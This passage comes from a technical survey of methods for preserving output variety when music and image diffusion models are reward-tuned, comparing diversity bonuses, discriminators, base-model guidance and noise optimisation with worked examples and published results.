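where $\bar r$ is the average over all $k$. This is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor. It makes the updates less noisy, so a style is less likely to disappear by chance, and it keeps tiny reward differences tiny. The best possible model is still the one that produces only the top-scoring clip, so LOOP reduces one cause of narrowing without providing an anchor. It needs no new data for audio, only the compute to generate several clips per prompt.

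D2-Align attributes collapse in image models to the reward model's biases, such as a bias toward one visual style, and changes the reward to correct the direction in which it pushes the generator. In music, the equivalent bias might be higher scores for loud, glossy production, and a developer could look for it by scoring versions of one track that differ only in their mix. A corrected reward can shrink the unfair gap in scores between styles, which preserves more of them at a given $\beta$. But one clip still scores highest under the corrected reward, so the point-mass argument still applies.

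D2-Align comes with DivGenBench, a test of how much variety image models lose after preference tuning. An audio version would need prompts that leave instruments, tempo and recording style open, and many clips generated from each. It would also need prompts that name an unfashionable sound, such as a lo-fi cassette recording or a solo harmonium, to check whether the tuned model can still produce it.

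## Rewarding variety directly

Most of the anchors described so far keep a tuned model close to its base model, so they can preserve variety but rarely add any. A diversity bonus, an extra reward for clips that differ from others generated with them, can make a style more common than it was before tuning. Researchers have computed this bonus from the distance between clips generated from the same prompt, from the Vendi score of a whole batch, and from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated music from real music.

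### Distance from the other clips of the prompt

The simplest bonus uses the group of clips that GRPO already generates for each prompt. Clip $i$ earns its main reward $r_i$ plus its average distance from the rest of the group:

$$R_i = r_i + \eta\, d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2$$

where $G$ is the number of clips, $e_i$ is the embedding of clip $i$, and $\eta$ is the weight of the bonus.

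Unlike a plain reward, this sum can favour a mixture. The guitar solo scores 0.80 and the techno beat scores 0.79. If the distance is 1 between the styles and 0 within each, $\eta = 0.05$, and a share $p$ of the clips are guitar, then the total is about $0.80 + 0.05(1-p)$ for a guitar clip and $0.79 + 0.05p$ for a techno clip. The totals are equal at $p = 0.6$. If guitar's share rises above 60%, techno has the higher total and training pushes guitar's share back down. The balance doesn't depend on how common techno was in the base model, whereas a KL penalty preserves the base model's proportions between equally good styles.

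In this example, the model keeps a style only if its reward is within the bonus weight $\eta$ of the best reward. If techno scored only 0.70, it would earn less than guitar at every mixture, even with the bonus, and the model would drop it.

The squared distance also favours extremes. If the embedding measured only tempo, and clips had to stay between 80 and 160 beats per minute, the bonus would be largest with half the clips at 80, half at 160 and none in between.

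### A diversity reward for MusicLM

Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2024) applied a distance bonus to music in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*. They tuned MusicLM, the token-based model, and their main aim was to make classifier-free guidance unnecessary. Guidance improves MusicLM's clips but makes them more alike, and it needs two predictions for every token. They trained the model to reproduce the guided predictions in one pass and added a reward for variety within each prompt:

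$$J = -L_{\text{guided}} + \eta\; \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{guided}}$ measures the mismatch with the guided model's predictions, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the embeddings of two clips from the same prompt. The embeddings come from an encoder trained to place excerpts of the same recording close together. Since the encoder doesn't rely on captions, it may separate two guitar solos that CLAP would place side by side. A different room or microphone may also count as variety.

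A developer normally has to choose $\eta$ before training. Cideron and colleagues avoid this by training one model for quality and another with a strong diversity reward, and then averaging their weights:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{\text{quality}} + \alpha\, \theta_{\text{diverse}}$$

Changing $\alpha$ moves the averaged model between the two without more training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either. In their human evaluation, a model made this way combined quality and diversity better than MusicLM with guidance.

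This is the closest existing test of a within-prompt bonus on music, but its main objective puts less pressure on variety than a listener reward does. The guided model still produces varied clips, so training MusicLM to imitate it doesn't push MusicLM towards a single clip. A bonus that works alongside imitation might need a much larger weight when the main objective is an aesthetics score.

### DRIFT: a distance bonus for images

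For images, Liu and colleagues built the distance bonus into a GRPO method called DRIFT. They measure distance with DreamSim, an encoder tuned on human judgements of visual similarity, and they cap each bonus at a value $\sigma$. They also normalise the two rewards separately within the group and add the results:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \eta\, A_i^{\text{div}}$$

This keeps the balance between reward and variety steady when the scale of the main reward changes during training. But when a group has nearly collapsed, normalisation turns tiny distances into advantages of ordinary size, which preserves both the pressure towards variety and any noise in the distances. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with a low cap. The bonus reached the cap early and variety fell quickly, after which noisy updates slowed improvement in the main reward. Training was steadier with a cap of 1 than with a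 cap of 2. Setting $\eta$ too high held back the main reward, and setting it too low failed to protect variety.

For each prompt, DRIFT also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half whose rewards are closest together. It does this to leave out images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise cause the largest updates. Liu and colleagues compared this with selecting images with widely spread rewards. Keeping the images with similar rewards gave 9% to 31% more diversity at equal reward, and 38% more reward at equal diversity.

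The last part of DRIFT adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly at the early denoising steps. This raised diversity by 3% to 15% at equal reward. Adding the noise only at generation time made no noticeable difference, so the gain came from training on a wider range of conditions.

Liu and colleagues tested the full method on two image models. The table gives results for PickScore, a predictor of human preference, with rewards rescaled from 0 to 1. DiverseGRPO, a related method, clusters the images in a group and strengthens the KL penalty at early steps.

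| | Stable Diffusion 1.5: DreamSim diversity | Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: DreamSim diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.748 | 0.27 | 0.647 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.59 | 0.376 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.62 | 0.444 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.65 | 0.440 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.92 | 0.469 | 0.91 |

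The DRIFT paper reports 3.88% to 81.42% more diversity at equal reward and 14.38% to 56.45% more reward at equal diversity, so the two figures for a model in the table may come from different points in training. Each percentage is an average over all the competing reward-tuning methods, including weak ones. Against GARDO alone, DRIFT's DreamSim diversity is 25% higher on the older model but only 6% higher on the newer one.

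The 81% refers to a measure of how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covers. The base model scores 1.00, DRIFT scores 0.17, and the competing methods score between 0.07 and 0.14, so DRIFT keeps more of the range than they do but still loses most of it. With a different preference reward, DiverseGRPO had the higher Vendi score on the older model, at 48.7 against 45.9.

The bonus in DRIFT changes which model is best, as in the example with guitar and techno, although Liu and colleagues offer a proof that it does not. If the proof held for the trained objective, the bonus could not cure collapse, since the best model for an unpenalised reward produces a single image. The proof uses a classical result about rewarding the change in some quantity at every step. Over a whole run, those changes add up to the final value minus the initial one, so the result requires the final value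 to be fixed. In DRIFT, the final value is the diversity of the finished image, which depends on the model, so the bonus amounts to an ordinary diversity bonus.

### The Vendi score of a batch

The Vendi score is computed for a whole batch $B$, whereas a distance bonus scores each clip separately. The reward is therefore $R(B) = \text{VS}(B)$. Because the Vendi score counts distinct kinds of clip, it doesn't favor two extremes as the distance bonus does.

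DRAGON, the only reward-tuning study of an audio diffusion model with an explicit diversity reward, uses the Vendi score. Bai and colleagues generate two clips for each of 40 prompts. They choose one clip per prompt, using a series of swaps to give the chosen 40 a higher Vendi score. Diffusion-KTO then trains the model with the chosen clips as good examples and the others as bad ones.

Suppose the set already contains two guitar solos and a piano piece, and the model generates another guitar solo and a techno beat for the next prompt. If different styles have zero similarity, adding the guitar solo gives a Vendi score of 1.75 and adding the techno beat gives 2.83, so the techno beat becomes the good example even if the prompt asked for a guitar.

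The procedure also compares clips only across prompts, because each set contains one clip per prompt. The reward, like the evaluation, therefore does not measure variety among clips of the same prompt. To reward that variety, a developer would have to compute a separate Vendi score for each prompt from several of its clips.

Bai and colleagues tuned one model on the Vendi score alone and another on a mixture of the Vendi and aesthetics rewards. For the mixture, they chose one of the two rewards at random at each training step, with equal probability, which avoided the common scale that a weighted sum would need. A developer could favour one reward by changing the odds, but Bai and colleagues report only the even split, which gives a single point on the tradeoff between the two rewards.

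| | Vendi score | Aesthetics: wins against base | CLAP score: wins against base | Dataset FAD with CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.23 | – | – | 0.107 |
| Aesthetics only | 10.78 | 85.2% | 52.2% | 0.129 |
| Vendi only | 17.23 | 21.1% | 14.1% | 0.546 |
| Alternating | 13.62 | 52.1% | 43.4% | 0.224 |

The reference for FAD is a set of held-out tracks from the collection that the base model was trained on.

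The Vendi reward works as an optimisation target, since tuning on it alone raised the Vendi score by 40.8%, but it made the music much worse. The average CLAP score fell from 0.300 to 0.142, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the clips became distorted.

They describe the alternating model more favorably, as producing "diverse high-quality music". Its Vendi score is 11.4% above the base model's, while tuning on aesthetics alone lowered the score by 11.8%, so the bonus reversed the loss of variety across prompts. Part of that gain depends on how they computed the score. The rise was only 4.6% on sets of 40 clips with each clip's nine CLAP embeddings kept separate instead of averaged.

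The evidence for high quality is weaker. The alternating model beat the base model on predicted aesthetics for 52.1% of 2,185 prompts, about two standard errors above an even split. Its average predicted score rose from 0.187 to 0.222, which is about 8% of the gain from tuning on aesthetics alone, where the score reached 0.619. Its clips also matched their prompts less well than the base model's.

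The alternating model's dataset FAD more than doubled. Its per-song FAD also worsened, and it had the better score for only 16.1% of prompts with CLAP and 18.5% with the diffusion system's own encoder. Dataset FAD can rise because clips are more varied than the reference tracks, but per-song FAD scores each clip separately, so variety between clips cannot affect it, and individual clips had evidently moved away from the reference tracks.

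That doesn't prove listeners would dislike them. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that FAD correlates weakly with human preferences for music. Bai and colleagues found that the CLAP version of per-song FAD used here barely matched human rankings of clips from the same prompt. Their listening test didn't settle the question because it included only the model tuned on aesthetics and one tuned on per-song FAD.

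On this evidence, the alternating model's output varies somewhat more across prompts than the base model's and is about as good according to one automatic predictor. These measurements are not enough to call it high-quality.

Another of their runs makes the bonus look less necessary. They tuned a model to lower its dataset FAD against the CLAP embeddings of 800 user-written prompts, with no diversity reward. Its Vendi score rose by 6.7%, it won 57.4% of comparisons on aesthetics and 55.8% on CLAP score, and its FAD to the held-out tracks was 0.114. Its gain in variety was more than half that of the alternating model, and it did better on every quality measure in the table. However, it had the best Vendi result of eight such runs, which lost 3.2% on average, so the gain may not repeat.

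### A discriminator that compares with real music

A bonus for difference sets no limit on how strange a clip can be, but a discriminator does, because it rewards resemblance to real music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to tune a symbolic model that accompanies a musician. The model chooses chords for a melody as it is played, without access to the notes to come.

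Reinforcement learning had made an earlier system of this kind, ReaLchords, better at matching the melody but very repetitive. One musician complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that sees only the chords and estimates the probability $D(y)$ that a sequence $y$ comes from a real song. The model earns

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log\left(1 - D(y)\right)$$

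They add this, with equal weight, to a reward for fitting the melody and a set of penalties for breaking simple rules.

The discriminator scores each sequence separately, so a fixed one would lead to collapse like any other reward. Variety comes from retraining it on the model's latest output. If real songs use a sequence with probability $q$, the model produces it with probability $p$, and training shows the discriminator equal numbers of each, the ideal discriminator gives $D = q/(q+p)$. The reward becomes

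$$R_{\text{adv}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

If a chord progression makes up 1% of real songs, the reward for it is about 0.02 when the model plays it half the time and 2.4 when the model plays it 0.1% of the time. The reward falls as the model uses a progression more often. The average reward is highest when $p = q$ for every sequence, so the reward doesn't push the model to become more varied than real music.

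This only works if the two networks improve at similar speeds. If the discriminator spots every generated sequence, the model has no useful signal to learn from. For the first 200 steps, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the chord model. After that, they updated it only when the average adversarial reward over the last three steps exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to the discriminator rating generated chords as about 63% likely to be real. Over 1,000 steps, this came to 67 updates.

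In the table, harmony is the share of moments when the melody note belongs to the current chord. Variety is the Vendi score of the chord sequences for a whole test set. The chord models were not trained on the second collection.

| | Test songs: harmony | Variety | Unseen collection: harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
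| Tuned without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Tuned with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

This is the cleanest test of a diversity reward in music so far, because the two setups differ only in whether they use the discriminator. Over three training runs, variety on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. Harmony rose from 0.477 to 0.497, but the standard deviation with the discriminator was 0.017, so it is safer to conclude only that harmony didn't fall. The discriminator also raised variety when GRPO replaced PPO, from 16.9 to 26.6.

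Both versions included a weak KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several possible next chords. The version without the discriminator was still no more varied than ReaLchords, which had no entropy bonus. The pretrained model was the most varied, much more so than the real songs in the unseen collection. But fewer than 40% of its melody notes fitted the chords, so some of that variety was probably mistakes, and restoring all of it would have been a poor goal.

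Twelve experienced musicians also played with the pretrained model, ReaLchords and the new system. On average, they rated the new system highest for fit, speed of adaptation and sense of control, and its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for the last two. The test didn't include the version without a discriminator, and ReaLchords was trained on less data, so the discriminator may not explain the whole difference.

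The variety scores have the same limitation as DRAGON's. Each melody receives one accompaniment, so the scores don't measure whether the same melody would receive different chords a second time. A discriminator given only the chords can't enforce this either, because a model could match the overall mix of chord sequences in real songs while always producing the same chords for a given melody. Wu and colleagues tried a discriminator given both the melody and the chords, but variety fell to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467. They suspect that it memorised particular pairs of melody and chords.

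An audio version would need real recordings, as DDRL does. Every generated clip has passed through the decoder, which leaves small traces in the sound. If the real clips haven't, the discriminator can tell the two apart by those traces instead of by the music. Passing the recordings through the same encoder and decoder removes that shortcut.

### How models exploit a bonus

Static and glitches can raise a diversity score, so a diversity bonus can make them more likely. The clips from DRAGON's Vendi-only model also moved far from real music by another measure, with average per-song FAD under the diffusion encoder rising from 30.8 to 80.6.

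The distortion occurred despite two precautions. Bai and colleagues scaled every ten-second excerpt to the same peak level before computing CLAP embeddings for the Vendi score, so a model could not increase its reward just by changing the volume. They also tied training to the base model, both through the KTO loss and by using the base model to supply about a tenth of the training clips.

Capping the bonus, as DRIFT does, limits how much reward an outlier can add. Suppose a good but unusual clip has a distance of 0.8 and a burst of static has a distance of 3. A cap of 1 reduces the static's lead in bonus from 2.2 to 0.2. The static still gets the larger bonus, so the main reward has to favor the good clip by more than 0.2 for it to score higher overall.

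GARDO's diversity term is stricter, because it gives nothing to images that score below their group's average. This protection depends on the reward model scoring unfamiliar sounds sensibly, which a predictor trained mostly on ordinary music may not do. It also weakens when every clip in a group is poor, because some will still score above the group's average unless all the scores are equal.

Rewarding variety can also lead a model to ignore the prompt, even when the audio sounds good. Given "solo piano", for example, a model can easily add variety by producing a drum loop. The alternating DRAGON model had no reward that discouraged this, since neither the Vendi score nor the aesthetics predictor uses the prompt. Its average CLAP score fell to 0.285, while tuning on aesthetics alone raised the score slightly, to 0.304. Adding the CLAP score to the rotation as a third reward is an obvious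 remedy to test.

Simple rules can catch failures that learned rewards miss. Wu and colleagues penalised invalid chord sequences, long silences, early endings and the same chord more than four times in a row. When they removed all four penalties, the model began to produce sequences that were not valid chords, even with the discriminator in place. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and variety to 25.1, close to the full system. Doubling the weight of the rules lowered harmony to 0.475 and variety to 25.7, and doubling the weight of the discriminator lowered harmony to 0.456 without adding variety. For audio, the trainer could use similar rules to reject output that is silent, clipped or cut off, before it computes any bonus.

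A model may also learn differences that affect only the output of the encoder used to compute the bonus. On the older image model, DRIFT leads GARDO by 25% in DreamSim distance, which DRIFT was trained to increase, but by 14% when measured with CLIP embeddings. Evaluation therefore needs a second encoder that was not used in training.

Developers can check for these weaknesses before training by taking a group of good clips from one prompt, replacing one with a hissing copy, a distorted copy or an unrelated track, and computing the total reward each time. If any replacement scores higher than the clip it replaced, training will probably teach the model to exploit the same weakness.

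## Recovering variety after training

A developer who finds that a tuned model has lost variety doesn't always have to retrain it. Some controls work during generation, and one of them uses the base model for part of the process.

### Starting with the base model

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues developed for image diffusion, lets the base model settle what kind of sample to make and the tuned model finish it. At each denoising step, both networks estimate the noise in the same latent, and the sampler uses a weighted average:

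$$\hat{\varepsilon}_t = \gamma(t)\, \varepsilon_{\text{base}} + (1 - \gamma(t))\, \varepsilon_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T - t}{T}\right)^{p}$$

Time $t$ falls from $T$, where the latent is pure noise, to 0, where it is clean. The power $p$ sets how long the base model stays in charge:

| Base model's share of the estimate | $t = T$ | $0.75T$ | $0.5T$ | $0.25T$ | $0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
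| $p = 1$ | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| $p = 2$ | 100% | 94% | 75% | 44% | 0% |
| $p = 5$ | 100% | 99.9% | 97% | 76% | 0% |

A one-number latent shows why the early steps matter most. Suppose guitar is at +1 and techno is at −1, with noise added as in training, so that $\sigma_t^2 = 1 - \alpha_t^2$. When $\alpha_t = 0.1$, near the start of generation, the best possible guess at the style from the noisy value is right 54% of the time. At $\alpha_t = 0.7$ it is right 84% of the time, and at 0.95 almost always. A tuned model that favours guitar can therefore push nearly all latents towards guitar early on, when they can still become either style. Later the style is settled, and the model can only refine it. Jena and colleagues ran a similar test, finishing samples from different noise levels, and reached both modes only from the noisier ones.

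The experiments compared AIG with two other ways of limiting DRaFT tuning, a KL penalty and LoRA scaling, which shrinks the small set of weights that tuning added. They covered two image models and two preference rewards. For each setting, reward was plotted against diversity, measured on 50 images for each of 40 prompts. AIG had the better trade-off between reward and diversity in all four combinations of model and reward, though by less with one of the rewards, HPSv2. The diversity measures compare the images with the base model's, which favours methods that run the base model, as AIG does. However, AIG also did well on the one measure that compares only the spread of the two sets of images, not their averages.

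In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. Each vote compared nine AIG images with nine from the DRaFT model for the same prompt, so people could see repetition. They favoured AIG for diversity and quality, and it did no worse on fit to the prompt. A few people voted far more often than the rest, but giving everyone equal weight hardly changed the result. The study didn't include LoRA scaling or the KL penalty, so only the automatic measures support the claim that AIG beats them.

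AIG roughly doubles the compute for denoising. A 40-step sampler with classifier-free guidance makes 80 passes through the network for each clip, and a second model raises that to 160. The extra memory is small if tuning trained only a few added weights, because one copy of the network can run with and without them. A developer could reduce the extra compute by skipping either model at steps where its share of the mix is negligible. With $p = 5$, leaving out the tuned model for the first half of the steps would cut the extra compute from 100% to 50%. But trying another value of $p$ needs no training, whereas each KL weight that Jena and colleagues tested took 32 GPU-hours of training.

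Switching abruptly from one model to the other adds no passes. Jena and colleagues left this for future work, but *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it for image models that distillation has made faster and less varied. The base model runs the first step or steps, and the distilled model does the rest. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports that most of the diversity returned when the base model ran only the first of four steps. A tiny adapter trained to imitate that first step raised one diversity measure by 48.3%, without using the base model at generation time. These results support the idea that early steps decide variety, but they come from distillation, which teaches a model to imitate its teacher. Reward tuning may do more damage to the later steps.

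### Mixing at a constant weight

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, mix the two models with the same weight throughout. If $w$ is the tuned model's share and the tuned model has reached its optimum under a KL penalty, the target is

$$b(x)^{1-w} \left[ b(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta} \right]^{w} = b(x)\, e^{w r(x)/\beta}$$

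up to a constant. This is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/w$, so a developer can strengthen the penalty after training. In the earlier example with piano, guitar and harp, a half-and-half mix would turn the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ into the one for $\beta = 0.2$ and raise the effective number of styles from 2.05 to 2.99.

The equivalence is approximate, because averaging the estimates at every noise level doesn't produce exactly this distribution. Jin and colleagues found a close match in a one-dimensional test, but in that test the optimal tuned model still put about 30% of its output in the less rewarded mode. They also stress the opposite use, setting $w$ above 1, which raises the reward further but weakens the base model's influence.

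A constant weight restores much less variety to a badly collapsed model. Suppose the base model splits evenly between guitar and techno, and tuning has cut techno to 0.1%. By the formula, an equal mix of the two models brings techno back to only 3%, and a mix that is 80% base model brings it to only 20%. AIG uses only the base model at the start, so if the style is decided then, techno could return to nearly half.

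### Earlier checkpoints and lower guidance

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and generating audio from an earlier one takes no extra compute. To choose one, they can plot reward against within-prompt variety for each checkpoint. Listeners already preferred the 200-round piano model to its base, which suggests that an early checkpoint can be good enough. A checkpoint chosen by reward alone, as in the song-generation study, may have lost much of its variety.

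Going back to an earlier checkpoint undoes all the later training. If the last thousand updates made recordings cleaner but removed techno, going back undoes both changes, whereas AIG can keep the cleaner late sampling steps. The two methods can also be combined. If the base model's early sampling steps produce poor melodies, a lightly tuned checkpoint could replace the base model in the AIG average.

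LoRA scaling is a finer version of the same compromise. It multiplies the added weights by a number between 0 and 1 and needs only one model. In tests by Jena and colleagues, it came close to AIG on Fréchet distance from the base model's images but recovered less of the base model's range. For music, *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* provides similar control by interpolating between the weights of two trained models.

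Lowering the guidance scale is cheaper still. Guidance at weight $w$ aims roughly at

$$p(x)^{1-w}\, p(x \mid c)^{w}$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's distribution without a prompt. Suppose that distribution splits evenly between guitar and techno, while the prompted one is 90% guitar. At $w = 3$, the odds of 9 to 1 become 729 to 1, and techno falls to 0.14%. At $w = 1$ it returns to 10%, and the sampler no longer needs the unprompted pass, which halves the compute.

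Lowering the guidance scale weakens the match to the prompt and often makes the sound rougher, since guidance improves both. It also reverses only the narrowing that guidance caused. If the prompted model itself produces techno once in a thousand clips, techno will still be that rare at $w = 1$. A model tuned with strong guidance may also sound worse without it, because the reward was never computed on unguided clips.

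### Choosing starting noises that differ

Another option is to keep the model as it is and look for starting noises that lead to different outputs. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, do this for image models. They draw four random noises for a prompt and generate the images. They then calculate how a small change in each noise would affect a loss:

$$L = -\frac{\lambda_q}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} r(x_i) \;-\; \lambda_d\, V(x_1, \dots, x_4) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_n}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \text{reg}(z_i)$$

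The first term rewards quality, the second rewards the diversity $V$ of the set, and the third keeps the length of each noise $z_i$ typical of Gaussian noise, because the model didn't learn to handle other lengths. The method repeatedly adjusts the noises to lower the loss until it reaches a target or its compute limit.

In the main results, $V$ was $\log\det(I + K)$, where $K$ is the matrix of similarities between image embeddings. $V$ ranges from 1.61 for four identical images to 2.77 for four unrelated ones. As with the Vendi score, making a single image very different can't raise $V$ much. In a user study, people preferred sets made with these two objectives to sets made with an average pairwise distance.

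The table compares the method with ordinary random noise and with a search that starts from 64 noise samples and keeps four. HPSv2 predicts human preference.

| | Vendi score (maximum 4) | DreamSim diversity | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, random noise | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, search | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, random noise | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
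| FLUX.1 schnell, search | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, optimised noise | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

The rise in DreamSim distance is better evidence of variety than the perfect Vendi score of 4.00, because the Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the objective. In a separate comparison on 80 simple prompts, with pairwise distance as the objective, people judged SDXL-Turbo's optimised sets more varied for 89% of prompts. They voted only on variety, so the result doesn't show whether the images were as good.

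Both models in the table are distilled, not reward-tuned, and with random noise they still produced about two distinct images out of every four. Variety would be harder to recover in a reward-tuned model that returns nearly the same output for every noise input, because the method relies on how the output changes with the noise.

The optimiser can also exploit its diversity measure. With DreamSim it sometimes blurred an image, and with colour histograms it favoured plain backgrounds. An audio version might muffle one clip or start another with a long silence.

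Each round took 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.09 seconds for FLUX on one data-centre GPU. The runs in the table allowed up to 150 and 80 rounds respectively, so a set of four could take about 50 seconds with SDXL-Turbo or 90 with FLUX. Harrington and colleagues noticed that optimisation mainly changed the broad, slow patterns in the noise, so they tried starting from pink noise, which has slightly more of these patterns. Without any optimisation, this raised FLUX's Vendi score from 2.01 to 2.21 and lowered HPSv2 from 0.304 to 0.297. Stronger versions left patchy artefacts.

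### Learning better noise for a reward

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, instead use the noise to raise a reward without changing the generator. Their method, LeNO, is therefore an alternative to reward tuning, not a repair for a tuned model. A second network predicts a correction to the starting noise from the prompt and the noise itself. In training, LeNO tries a group of 32 slightly different corrections to the same noise, scores the resulting images and reinforces the better corrections, much as GRPO does with whole outputs. At generation time it applies one correction, which takes one extra network pass, whereas Harrington and colleagues optimise afresh for every set.

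On SDXL-Turbo, LeNO raised PickScore from 21.93 to 22.72 and ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02. To check variety, Kim and colleagues generated eight images for each of 100 prompts. After 800 training steps, models trained on three different rewards had within-prompt diversity between 99.2% and 105.5% of the original level by two measures.

One likely reason is that each correction depends on its starting noise, so different noises can move to different good images nearby. A penalty on the size of the corrections also caps the KL divergence between the corrected noises and ordinary ones. Because the generator is frozen, its outputs can't diverge by more than the noises do.

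This is the best retention of within-prompt variety of any reward method covered here, but the check at step 800 may miss later losses, since the settings list 5,000 training steps for these models. Harrington and colleagues also treat SDXL-Turbo as collapsed, so keeping all its variety still leaves it with little. The reward gains were modest compared with search, since choosing the best of 800 random noises gave an ImageReward of 1.20. LeNO's target applies the usual reweighting by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ to noises, so a weak enough penalty would still favour the noises that lead to one image.

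In a second test, on protein structures, the share of usable designs from the smaller model rose from 15% to 31%. Variety fell slightly, with the average similarity between structures rising from 0.34 to 0.38.

### What changes for audio

The experiments with AIG, noise optimisation for variety and LeNO use images, and LeNO's also use proteins. In music, there are partial precedents in the MusicLM work on guidance and weight averaging, and in the piano study's shorter and longer runs, but neither used a diffusion model. Harrington and colleagues cite DITTO (2024), which optimises starting noise for music, as one of several earlier methods that improve one output at a time.

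Clip length would change the timing of AIG. In the one-number example, the best guess at the style was right 54% of the time when $\alpha_t = 0.1$. If the latent had 100 such numbers, all carrying the same style, the guess would be right 84% of the time at the same noise level, because each number adds evidence. The genre of a long clip may therefore settle sooner than that of a short one. A drum fill in one bar affects few numbers, so it settles later. A base model that runs only the first few steps could bring back lost genres but leave the tuned model's usual drum fill in every track.

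Both models must also use the same encoder, decoder and noise schedule, or their estimates can't be averaged sensibly. Reward tuning normally doesn't change these. But when the models' estimates differ greatly, the average may be a latent that neither model would produce, so developers should listen for artefacts at intermediate weights.

Noise optimisation is harder to transfer to audio. The calculation has to run backwards through the audio encoder that measures diversity, the decoder and every denoising step, which would take a lot of memory in a many-step music model like Bai and colleagues'. Novack and colleagues' few-step sound-effects model looks like a more practical place to start, both for noise optimisation and for LeNO. Pink noise would also need a new definition, because an image latent has height and width, but in an audio latent like Bai and colleagues' only time has a natural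 order. Slow patterns would have to run along time, not across the 32 numbers in each vector.

### Styles the tuned model has lost

Controls that use only the tuned model can't restore a style it no longer produces. If techno has fallen to one clip in a thousand, a search over 64 starting noises has a 6% chance of finding any. If no starting noise leads to techno, neither search nor optimisation can find it. Harrington and colleagues saw a small version of this with one diversity measure. When a prompt asked for a surfboard and the first image lacked one, optimisation didn't add it.

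The missing style then has to come from the base model, or from a checkpoint saved before the loss. Even AIG can fail here, because the tuned model still finishes the clip. Jena and colleagues assume that every kind of output from the base model has a high-reward version close by. They expect this to hold for changes of style but not for changes in the number or position of objects. A tuned model that can no longer produce techno may turn a half-formed techno track into something like its usual guitar piece. Relying on the base model for longer would protect the track but give up more of the reward. Anyone tuning a model should therefore keep the base weights, and a user who has only the tuned weights can't use AIG.

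## Comparing methods and choosing one

The studies described so far used different models, rewards and test prompts, so a developer can't rank their methods by comparing published scores. Even within one study, the method that keeps the most variety may simply be the one that changed the model least.

### Comparing variety at equal reward

An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows why comparing methods is difficult. Their full method, SQDF, reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.58. When they removed the network that predicts the finished image from a noisy one, diversity was higher, at 0.62, but the aesthetic score was only 7.10. We can't tell from these scores whether the network reduces variety or the model without it had just learned less by the time training stopped.

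A fair comparison tests each method at several strengths and plots variety against reward as a curve. Nearly every method has a setting that controls its strength, such as $\beta$ for a KL penalty, $\eta$ for a diversity bonus or $p$ for Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG). Checkpoints saved during training add points to the curve without extra training. If one method's curve lies above another's at every reward, that method keeps more variety whatever the target reward. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much reward the developer needs. To compare images side by side, Kang and colleagues used each method's checkpoint at an aesthetic score of 8.0, or its best checkpoint if it never reached that score.

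The range of settings has to be wide. Jena and colleagues tried eight KL weights between 0.1 and 50. Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Anyone who tested the smaller model only at 10 would have concluded that the penalty ruins it. Eight runs at 32 GPU-hours each take 256 GPU-hours for one model and one reward, which helps explain why so many papers report a single setting.

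Methods also need to be compared at similar budgets. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) introduced LOOP, which compares each sample with the average of the others for its prompt. With four images per prompt, LOOP reached an aesthetic score of 7.71, compared with 6.68 for the policy-gradient method DDPO. Both methods used the same number of training prompts, but LOOP generated four times as many images. With two images per prompt, it scored 6.73, hardly better than DDPO. This comparison is useful to a developer with few prompts, but one with limited compute would need results for both methods at the same number of generated images.

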